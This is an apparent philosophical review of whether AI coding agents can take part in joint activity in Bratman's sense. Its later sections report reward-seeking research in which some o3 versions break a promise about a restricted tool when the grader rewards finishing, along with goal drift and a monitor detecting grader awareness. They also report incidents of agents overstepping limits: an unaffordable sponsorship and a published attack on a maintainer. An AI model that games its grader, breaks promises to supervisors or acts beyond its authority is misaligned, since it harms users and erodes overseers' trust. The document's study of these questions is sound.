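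To enter the compact, an agent would have to understand and accept the team's goals, know its role, say when it cannot continue, and read other members' signals. In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought no machine could do this fully, and compared the best agents they could foresee to young children. Some of their examples are now out of date. For example, they wrote that a route planner can find the fastest route but not the least confusing one, which depends on what the traveller already knows. A language model can ask travellers what they know, although the reasoning models that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested seldom asked such questions.

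Klein and colleagues also require agents to be able to negotiate goals when circumstances change. An agent should show which goals it is pursuing and which it might adopt, so that people can see the consequences before they agree to a change. They illustrate the risk of failing to do this with a flight-simulator study by Sarter and Woods. Pilots entered altitude limits for the approach to one runway, and air traffic control then moved the flight to the parallel runway. When the pilots entered the new runway, the software deleted the altitude limits, although they still applied. A human co-pilot would have known that only the runway had changed. Of the 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed the deletion, and another 12 noticed but could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

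This requires little negotiation from the agent, which mainly has to disclose its goals and accept new ones. But an agent can still help a person choose between their own goals. For example, the coding agent might point out that if the payment program never sends a second request, nobody will pay twice, but some payments will fail. The person then has to decide how many failed payments are acceptable, which their original instructions didn't specify.

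### Eleven questions from Bratman's three features

Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, uses Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity to organise research on robots, smart products and software agents. Each of his three features yields questions for designers:

| Bratman's feature | Cila's questions, in brief |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the joint activity | 1. Can users see the agent's intentions and the rules it follows? 2. What task should it perform? |
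| Mutual responsiveness | 3. How much autonomy should it have? 4. Which of its decisions need the user's awareness or approval? 5. How should it intervene? 6. When and how should control change hands? 7. How can users understand how it works and why it acts as it does? 8. How should designers explain its intentions and behaviour? 9. How can the two establish common ground? |
| Commitment to mutual support | 10. When and how should it offer help? 11. How can it best ask for help? |

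The first question covers what an agent should do when its users want different things. Cila cites a study of voice assistants that asked what the assistant should say when a woman asks where her daughter-in-law is. Household members need to know how the assistant would respond before they start using it. An example for the sixth question is Tariff Agent, a program that looks for the cheapest electricity tariff each day. The user can let it switch tariffs by itself or limit it to making suggestions, and can change this setting at any time.

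The last question follows from Bratman's commitment to support, which requires people to help the agent as well as the agent to help them. People usually expect machines to help them, but research with robots suggests that they will also help machines. In one study, a robot that had to find a team member in a pink hat succeeded 83 per cent of the time by asking passers-by for help.

Cila uses Bratman's features to describe and organise the field, without claiming that agents must copy human cooperation. She argues that designers should exploit the ways in which agents differ from people, such as their endless patience. She also thinks people should always oversee what an agent does, which Bratman does not require of two people painting a house together.

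Cila's eleven questions leave out much of Bratman's first feature, commitment to the joint activity. For Bratman, this means that each participant intends that they do it together. The two questions under that heading concern whether users can see what the agent intends and which task it should have. A designer could answer all eleven well for a coding agent that aims only to pass the tests, as long as the agent says so, explains its changes and lets the person overrule it. Such an agent would be much safer than one that hid its aim, because the person could notice the mismatch, but the person and the agent still would not share the goal of removing the fault. The questions are also untested as a set, since Cila derived them from a review of earlier work and left later projects to build and evaluate agents with them.

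### Ranking how a task should be done

Two people can agree on an outcome but disagree about how to reach it. Schneider and Miller address this with *operationalized intent*, which ranks quality goals, or goals about how someone should do a task, such as quickly or cautiously. The system estimates the operator's ranking to make choices the operator would approve of.

Suppose the person repairing the payment program has three quality goals, which can be ranked in six ways: a small change to the code, fast payments and a clear record of errors. If the person chooses a small change that slows payments slightly over a large one that doesn't, the agent can rule out the three rankings that put speed above smallness. If the person then accepts a larger change to get a clearer record, the only ranking left is record first, then smallness, then speed. Six quality goals would have 720 possible rankings.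 Each choice between two goals at best halves the number left, so the agent could need ten choices to find the right one.

A ranking leaves out how much more one goal matters than another. Someone who ranks a small code change above fast payments might still refuse to add ten seconds to every payment to save one line of code. A ranking of quality goals also doesn't specify what outcome the task should achieve. Two agents could both prefer small changes and clear records while one aimed to remove the fault and the other to pass the tests.

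### An explicit layer of goals

Molinaro and colleagues propose that workplaces keep a lasting record of goals that both people and AI systems can consult and revise. Since human goals are layered, often unspoken and liable to change, the record has to state them, show how they are connected and be updated as they change.

Each entry answers seven questions. For the payment program, it might look like this:

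| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | No customer pays twice for one order |
| Who? | The person who requested the repair |
| Who else? | Customers, and the staff who issue refunds |
| When? | Before Friday's release |
| Where? | The payment program, its tests and the log of bank replies |
| Why? | Customers should be able to trust their bills |
| How? | Stop the program from treating a slow reply as a lost request |

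The answers to "why" and "how" link the entry to larger and smaller goals. These links form a network, since one goal can serve several others and two goals can interfere with each other. An agent that read this entry would have reason to doubt that its ten-second wait is long enough, because a reply can always take longer.

The record also distinguishes goals that a person has written or approved from goals that a system has inferred. An agent can infer likely goals from what people do, as the kitchen robot did with the cucumber, but this evidence is about the past, so a system that explains last month's meetings perfectly may still be wrong about what their organiser wants to do next. Because people can also overlook their own goals, Molinaro and colleagues want systems to suggest goals and people to decide which to adopt. They cite a study in which people asked to list their objectives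 left out many that they later recognised as important. In another study they cite, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI system had written, even when the system's goals were equally relevant and better worded.

If people have to approve every change to the record, they will soon tire of it, but if the system makes changes by itself, its guesses may gradually replace their goals. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that the system ask when different readings of a goal would lead to substantially different actions. The coding agent could then choose a variable name by itself, but would have to ask whether two deliberate presses of the button count as one order.

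This is a position paper, and Molinaro and colleagues do not report building or testing a complete goal layer. According to *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams*, researchers found that giving agents files of background information about their work made the agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success. This gives some reason for caution, because it shows that more context is not always useful. It doesn't refute the proposal, since such files need not contain the reasons and connections that Molinaro and colleagues want to record.

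Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can have an accurate record of a goal and still fail to act on it. They call the goal layer "infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution to alignment itself". They also warn that a record of what every worker is trying to do could become a tool for surveillance, and say that managers should not be able to see every goal.

### When a recorded goal outlives its meaning

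Suppose the payment company keeps the rule "no customer may ever pay twice for one order", and six months later starts letting customers pay in instalments but doesn't change the rule. An agent that consults the rule would block the second instalment. The person who wrote it was thinking of accidental charges, but didn't say so because, at the time, any second charge for an order was an accident.

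*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* addresses this kind of change. It defines *coordination continuity* as the extent to which people and agents keep a workable basis for acting together as their work develops. To maintain that basis, they need to know a written goal's status, such as whether it is current, whether later decisions have replaced it, and whether everyone still accepts it. That status can vary with who is using the goal and for what.

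The paper describes a cycle in which team members build a shared understanding, act on it, let their understandings diverge and then rebuild it. Some divergence is harmless, and constant checking would waste time, so teams should rebuild their understanding before "consequential moments", when someone is about to rely on a goal whose status is uncertain and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo. If the agent blocks one instalment by mistake, the error is easy to fix. But before refunding every second payment from the past six months, the agent should ask whether the rule still applies as written.

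Three cases informed these ideas. The first is a team of scientists who work with large biological datasets. The researchers followed four of them from March to June 2026 through interviews, five observed working sessions and some of their chats with an AI system. Before its agent did any analysis, the team had it ask the group questions one at a time, and three members each gave a different answer to one of them. These sessions helped the scientists agree, but much of what they said to one another never reached the agent or the written specification. Colleagues who later took over the work could see what the agent had done but often not why.

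The second case is a machine-learning team that plans its work by the quarter and reviews it every two weeks. In a workshop and interviews, seven members described how everyone could believe they were pursuing the same objective while understanding its priorities or success criteria differently. They often didn't notice these differences until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

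The third case is the researchers' own team, which kept its goals, plans and meeting transcripts in a shared store called the Assembly from March to October 2026. Its agents consulted the written goals first, but the team's thinking changed in conversation and the team often didn't update those goals. The transcripts could have shown what had changed, but at 186 there were too many to check easily.

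The cases show that written goals can go stale in this way, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does. They cover a few small knowledge-work teams, with no comparison group. AI systems helped analyse the interviews, which may have affected the themes the researchers found. The researchers also used the cases to develop their framework, so the same cases can't test it. The paper isn't independent support for the goal layer either, because both papers come from Microsoft and share an author, Lev Tankelevitch. The Assembly is the most persuasive case on the main point, even though the team was studying itself. Its members set out to make their goals machine-readable and had good reason to keep them current, but they report that they failed to do so.

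### Why feeling like a team is weak evidence

If written goals can mislead, researchers might ask people whether they and the agent are working towards the same thing. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two questionnaires about the experience of cooperation. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as that it was dependable or made clear what it wanted to achieve. It draws on work by Klein and colleagues and later work by Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team, the partner's contribution and the respondent's own. People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

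Attig and colleagues tested the scales in three studies with 409 people in total. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and have to build sequences together with the help of a few hints. Each student played two games with another person, two with an agent that followed rules derived from human play, and two with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it learned from the results of many games. The average ratings were:

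| Partner | Partner's cooperativity | "Worked together towards a goal" | Teaming overall | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Trained agent | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The rules of Hanabi give both players the same goal, a high joint score. Yet students' agreement that they and their partner had worked together towards a goal fell from 4.9 with another person to 2.9 with the trained agent. The partner's style of play is the likely reason. The trained agent had learned by playing with the rule-based one, and agents that learn with a single partner typically play worse with anyone else. Students found out whether their partner was human before they filled in the questionnaire, which may have affected the comparison with people but cannot explain the gap between the two agents.

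The students may have been right, because two players who can't make sense of each other's moves are hardly acting together. If so, the ratings reflect how well the players coordinated, not whether they were aiming at the same outcome, which was fixed throughout.

High ratings are no better evidence of a shared goal. In the third study, 133 drivers rated the cooperativity of Tesla's trip planner, which recommends routes and charging stops. Their answers were highly consistent across the 14 statements (Cronbach's α = 0.91, where 1 is the maximum). Attig and colleagues left out the teaming questions because they thought the planner had too little agency to be a teammate. People can evidently give consistent answers about how cooperative a system is even when it is only a tool.

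The second study, reported in *Understanding successful human–AI teaming* (Attig, Winzer and colleagues, 2026), shows that a difference in goals can affect people's impressions when they can see it. In the study, 182 people used four versions of a chatbot to correct factual errors in short encyclopedia articles. One version did only what the user asked, and another also supplied sources for its corrections. A third simplified the text without being asked, which conflicted with the user's goal, and a fourth did not help with the errors. People preferred the version that supplied sources. They valued a chatbot's initiative only when it did not undermine what they were trying to do.

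Users could see the simplified text on the screen. In the payment case, the person sees a clear report and a list of passed tests, but nothing that shows whether the agent was trying to remove the fault or to pass the tests. Both kinds of agent could get top ratings for being dependable and supportive until a bank took twelve seconds to reply.

The teaming questionnaire does include two statements that concern goals more directly. One says that the person put aside their own goals for the partner, and the other says that the partner did the same for them. Both worked badly in Hanabi. Answers to the first were almost unrelated to answers to the rest of the questionnaire, and students were least confident about how to answer the second. Attig and colleagues suggest that players with identical goals had nothing to put aside. The statements might be more informative where goals can conflict,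 but the second would still require people to judge what an agent had given up when they couldn't see its goals. A more direct test is to give the agent a task in which the two possible goals require different actions, and see which action it takes.

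## Whether an AI agent can meet Bratman's conditions

A person and a coding agent repair the payment program together in Bratman's full sense only if both meet his conditions. Current agents seem to meet some of these conditions, but others are hard even to test. An agent that fails one might still act jointly with a person in a less demanding sense.

### Having intentions at all

Functionalists hold that a state is an intention if it plays the role of an intention, whatever it is made of. Bratman's theory suits this view because he identifies intentions by their role in planning. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take a similar approach, asking whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act.

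Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for states with this role inside language models. In *#26 Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he lists five marks of an intention. It directs behaviour instead of describing the world, it can concern the near or distant future, and it can be specific or abstract. It also involves commitment, meaning that it settles on one option and resists reconsideration, and it guides further planning.

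Williams applies these marks to two discoveries. In one, researchers showed models pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", and isolated an internal pattern that makes a model produce opposites. When they inserted this pattern while a model was processing the single word "common", the model answered "rare". In the other, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude the first line of a couplet, about someone grabbing a carrot. A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line. It then influenced that line's last word, "rabbit", and the words leading up to it.

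Williams finds fairly strong evidence of planning and of a range in time and abstraction, and some evidence that the states direct behaviour. The states do worst on commitment. He concludes that they resemble intentions in some respects but not others, and that there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether they are intentions.

For Bratman, commitment distinguishes intentions from desires. A long repair gives an agent more opportunity to show commitment than a line of verse does. Suppose the coding agent decides to give every order a unique number, so that the bank can recognise a repeated request, and writes this plan in a file that it consults as it works. If the plan works like an intention, the agent will look for somewhere to store the numbers, avoid changes that would delete them, and not start afresh whenever a test fails. A functionalist could count the file as part of the agent's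 intention. But the file must control what the agent does, and we can't assume it will, since the bargaining models dropped plans they had just announced.

Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, argues against some philosophers' view that intentions about the future require concepts, and that concepts require language. Kaufmann's example is the chimpanzees of the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast, which hunt in groups. A chimpanzee might anticipate, before the hunt begins, that it will drive the prey towards another. Kaufmann thinks that such chimpanzees have individual intentions with meshing subplans, as Bratman requires, but represent these plans without concepts. Kaufmann acknowledges that this reading is very controversial, because the chimpanzees might simply be pursuing the same prey at the same time.

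If Kaufmann is right, an agent does not need human concepts to have intentions. But this does little to show that language models have intentions, since nobody doubts their command of language. Chimpanzees have bodies, needs and an evolutionary history that make it natural to credit them with aims, and language models lack all of these. Williams raises a related difficulty. On one view, function depends on history, so the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. Training a model only to predict the next word of existing texts does not similarly select its internal states for directing action. Training it on the results of what it writes might, so the case for intentions is stronger for a coding agent trained to complete tasks than for a model that has only learned to predict text.

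Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching a model's internal features with beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile a method, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behaviour. However, very different goals can produce the same behaviour.

### Why good behaviour does not reveal the goal

If the tests are thorough, a coding agent would make the same repair whether it aimed to remove the fault or only to pass the tests. Someone who first thought the two goals equally likely would have no reason to favor either after seeing a hundred such repairs.

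A task that requires different actions for the two goals is more informative, unless the agent recognises it as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this. The paper studies *reward-seeking*, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers, for example during training. When the researchers told models in the prompt that the grader would reward something other than what the user wanted, one model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

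Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed through further training instead of through the prompt. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If *f* is one of the two styles, the measure is:

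gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and users prefer the alternative) − (rate of *f* when users prefer *f* and the grader prefers the alternative)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to include both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that users shared it, and adopt the style to please them. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each model was trained to please.

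They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

In the experiment most relevant to joint activity, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool that it needs to complete its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

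| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

According to the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the late version broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the fall to 9 per cent is the striking result. The late version could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

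These were unfinished versions from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The documents also made the early version more honest whichever way round the preferences were, perhaps because they kept mentioning honesty. Still, the results show that training can produce a model that cooperates only while it believes cooperation earns reward. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, so the results do not show that any particular coding agent on the market is a reward-seeker.

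Bratman allows people to have different reasons for a joint activity, so a defender of the agent could compare the reward to a wage. A painter who works for money can still intend that the house be painted. But a painter who leaves the back of the house bare whenever he knows the inspector will look only at the front does not intend that the house be painted. The wage has replaced that goal instead of giving him a reason to pursue it. A coding agent that would leave the fault in place whenever the tests missed it is in the same position.

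### Repairing the program together

An agent that did aim to remove the fault would still have to intend that it and the person remove it *together*, which means treating the person's part as something it is trying to bring about. Suppose the person has offered to ask the bank how long its replies can take. An agent with this intention would work on something else until the answer came, rather than guess a figure just because guessing was quicker. The small cooking programs that ignored most of their partners' openings did badly on a similar test.

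For subplans to mesh, the agent's way of reaching the goal must be compatible with the person's other plans for it. *Acting with AI* describes a failure that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Bratman requires only that people intend their plans to mesh, so a single clash does not show that the agent lacked this intention. But an agent that had it would have asked Heyneman what he could spend before agreeing to anything, because it could not otherwise tell whether the sponsorship fit his plans.

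Persistence requires the agent to keep its intention as long as the person does. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn that an agent's goals may shift gradually when it works for a long time without oversight. The change can be hard to detect because it affects behaviour only slightly. After many failed attempts, an agent repairing the payment program might start trying to stop the error messages instead of the double charges.

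The person may also fail to meet this condition. Nora's intention to paint the house with Tom depends on Tom's intention. If the coding agent gave up, the person could start another agent within a minute and carry on. The person's intention may depend only on having some agent to work with, rather than on this particular one.

Common knowledge requires each party to have evidence of the other's intentions. The agent has the person's instructions. The person can read the agent's report, its code and sometimes its written reasoning, but these may leave out things that influenced the agent. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

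Asking the agent about its intentions helps only if it can report its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments that inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and examined what the models reported. In some scenarios, the models noticed and correctly identified an inserted concept, so they have some access to their internal states. But recognising an inserted concept is much easier than reliably explaining why they made a program wait ten seconds. The paper also points out that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from an invented account.

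Responsiveness is easier to observe. An agent can change its code after an objection, take over a step that the person finds difficult, and follow a long exchange. *Acting with AI* counts such behaviour as part of the "functional illusion" of cooperation. On Bratman's account, the responsiveness must track the joint activity. An agent that changes its code only until the person stops complaining is tracking the complaints instead.

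The same problem affects mutual support. Developers train agents to be helpful, so ordinary help is weak evidence that an agent is committed to the repair. Unrequested help that no test would reward is better evidence. Suppose every test has passed, but the agent notices that customers using an old version of the shop's app can still be charged twice. An agent committed to stopping double charges would mention this. Mutual support also requires the person to be willing to help, for instance by finding a bank record that the agent has no permission to open.

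### Partner, product or something in between

Some philosophers think no evidence of this kind would be enough. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney start from Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. A man drawing a robot can explain why he shades its arm a certain way. If an AI tool draws the arm, he may be able to say only that the tool drew it that way. If a human collaborator drew it, he could rely on the collaborator to know the reason, as an actor relies on a playwright's understanding of the whole play. Zhang and Varshney argue that this reliance requires a conscious partner who can give and accept reasons, which an AI system can only simulate.

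In the payment case, the person can ask why the agent chose ten seconds, object that replies sometimes take longer, and watch it change the design. To dismiss this as a simulation, Zhang and Varshney need two premises: that the agent is not conscious, and that exchanging reasons requires consciousness. They assert the first more than they argue for it, and Bratman's conditions do not explicitly include the second. A related worry is harder to answer because it does not depend on consciousness. The reason an agent gives may not be the reason it acted on, and the person would then be objecting to an explanation that had no influence on the code.

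Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If so, an agent that writes "I'll remove the fault" has promised nothing. The person could still treat these words as evidence of what the agent is likely to do, and plan around that. But the two could not form the joint commitments that Smith and Cohen describe, since these require a sincere acceptance.

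Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to the word "collaboration" for a different reason. They accept that a machine can have considerable freedom in how it pursues its goals, but argue that the goals always come from at least one human, whose interests may differ from those of the person using the machine. A company that sells a coding agent might want customers to use it as much as possible, while the customer wants the repair finished. Calling the agent a collaborator makes it easy to forget that the company's interests may shape what the agent does.

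Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, also hold that machines do not choose their own ends, but conclude that people and machines can still act jointly in a minimal sense. They deny that joint action requires a complex system of beliefs and desires, because infants and some animals seem to manage without one. They also deny that it requires a biological mind, because there may be more than one way to be an agent. They recommend treating a machine in a joint activity as fully rational about means but as having nothing to contribute about ends. Other philosophers allow a weak kind of partnership wherever a machine works towards a goal people have set, and reserve the strong kind for conscious beings.

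Part of Strasser and Wilby's view is now out of date. They thought that comparing and reconsidering ends would require a general intelligence that was unlikely to arrive soon, but a language model can now point out that two of a user's goals conflict and argue for one of them. A model that does this contributes to the discussion of ends, though this is not the same as having ends of its own.

The experiments on o3 also cast doubt on the premise that people choose a machine's ends. OpenAI did not intend the model to put its grader's approval above honesty, but training seems to have produced this tendency, which sometimes prevailed over what the developers wanted. Evans, Robbins and Bryson warn users about ends that belong to somebody else, but an agent can also pursue an end that nobody chose for it.

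### Authority

Even an agent with the right intentions would not be the person's equal. The person decides what needs repairing and can overrule or stop the agent, whereas Bratman's account of small-scale activity leaves authority out. In the 2022 lecture, Bratman mentions "special asymmetric cases" in which one person controls how another acts and can therefore intend that the other act that way. Someone who controls a coding agent could intend on this basis that the two of them repair the program, without relying on any intention of the agent's. The agent has no such control, so it would have to rely on the person's continuing to intend the repair, as equals rely on each other. Bratman's solution to Velleman's problem would then apply only to the agent.

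People can act together under authority, however. Zhang and Varshney describe a ship's crew in a storm. The captain knows they are making for harbour, while the sailors haul ropes without knowing the whole plan. They still act jointly, because they can explain what they are doing in terms of what the ship is doing and can rely on the captain for the rest. Zhang and Varshney do not extend this account to machines, but a functionalist could. The agent would rely on the person to know why the double charges matter, and the person would rely on the agent to know how the new code works. An agent that aims only to pass the tests would be more like a sailor who hauls ropes to please the mate and does not care where the ship goes.

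Bratman has also extended his planning theory to organised institutions, in which some people have authority over others. For a coding agent that works inside a company, the extended theory could explain why the company's rules entitle the person to give the agent instructions. It would not show that the agent takes part in the institution, because payroll software also runs according to the company's rules and nobody thinks the software accepts them. To participate as an employee does, the agent would need plans of its own that the rules help to shape. This extension therefore leaves open whether the agent has intentions at all.

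### Who is responsible when the plans come apart

Courts have to assign responsibility for harm before philosophers settle these disputes. *Acting with AI* proposes that courts look for failures of Bratman's conditions in the log of instructions, actions and approvals rather than in theories about the agent's mind. The paper denies that AI systems form the intentions Bratman describes, citing only a 2004 article, but its proposal does not depend on this denial.

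The proposal builds on existing law. A client who specifies only the result and leaves the methods to an independent contractor is generally not liable for harm those methods cause. Users are often in a similar position with AI agents, since the user decides what to do and the agent decides how. Liability may then fall on whoever built or deployed the agent. The paper applies this reasoning to four cases, including a scenario based on lawsuits against a chatbot company.

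| Case | What went wrong | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| An agent agrees to a sponsorship that its user can't afford | The sponsorship was never part of the user's plan | The developer or provider, if nothing limited spending or required approval; the user too, if they knowingly gave the agent authority to spend |
| Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | The lawyers and the system had no common knowledge of how reliable the citations were | The developer, if the display hid the uncertainty; the lawyers, if it warned them |
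| A companion chatbot drifts into encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm | Every condition failed | The developer |
| A coding agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer who rejected its code | The operator had authorised coding and blogging, but had not reviewed the attack | The developer or deployer, if the agent could publish without review; the operator, depending on how much freedom they knowingly gave it |

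*Acting with AI* also recommends safeguards that correspond to Bratman's conditions. An agent should describe any step with serious financial or irreversible effects and wait for approval, so that the step becomes part of the user's plan. It should show how certain it is, which supports common knowledge. It should also check from time to time that it is still pursuing what the user wants, which supports responsiveness.

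In the payment case, the person set the goal and the agent chose the ten-second wait, so the proposal would treat the agent much like a contractor. A court would ask whether the agent should have explained the risk of slower replies before the program went live. It could decide this without knowing whether the agent had aimed to remove the fault or only to pass the tests, and the log might look the same either way. The developer needs to know the agent's aim because better information about the bank could be wasted on an agent that was trying only to pass the tests.
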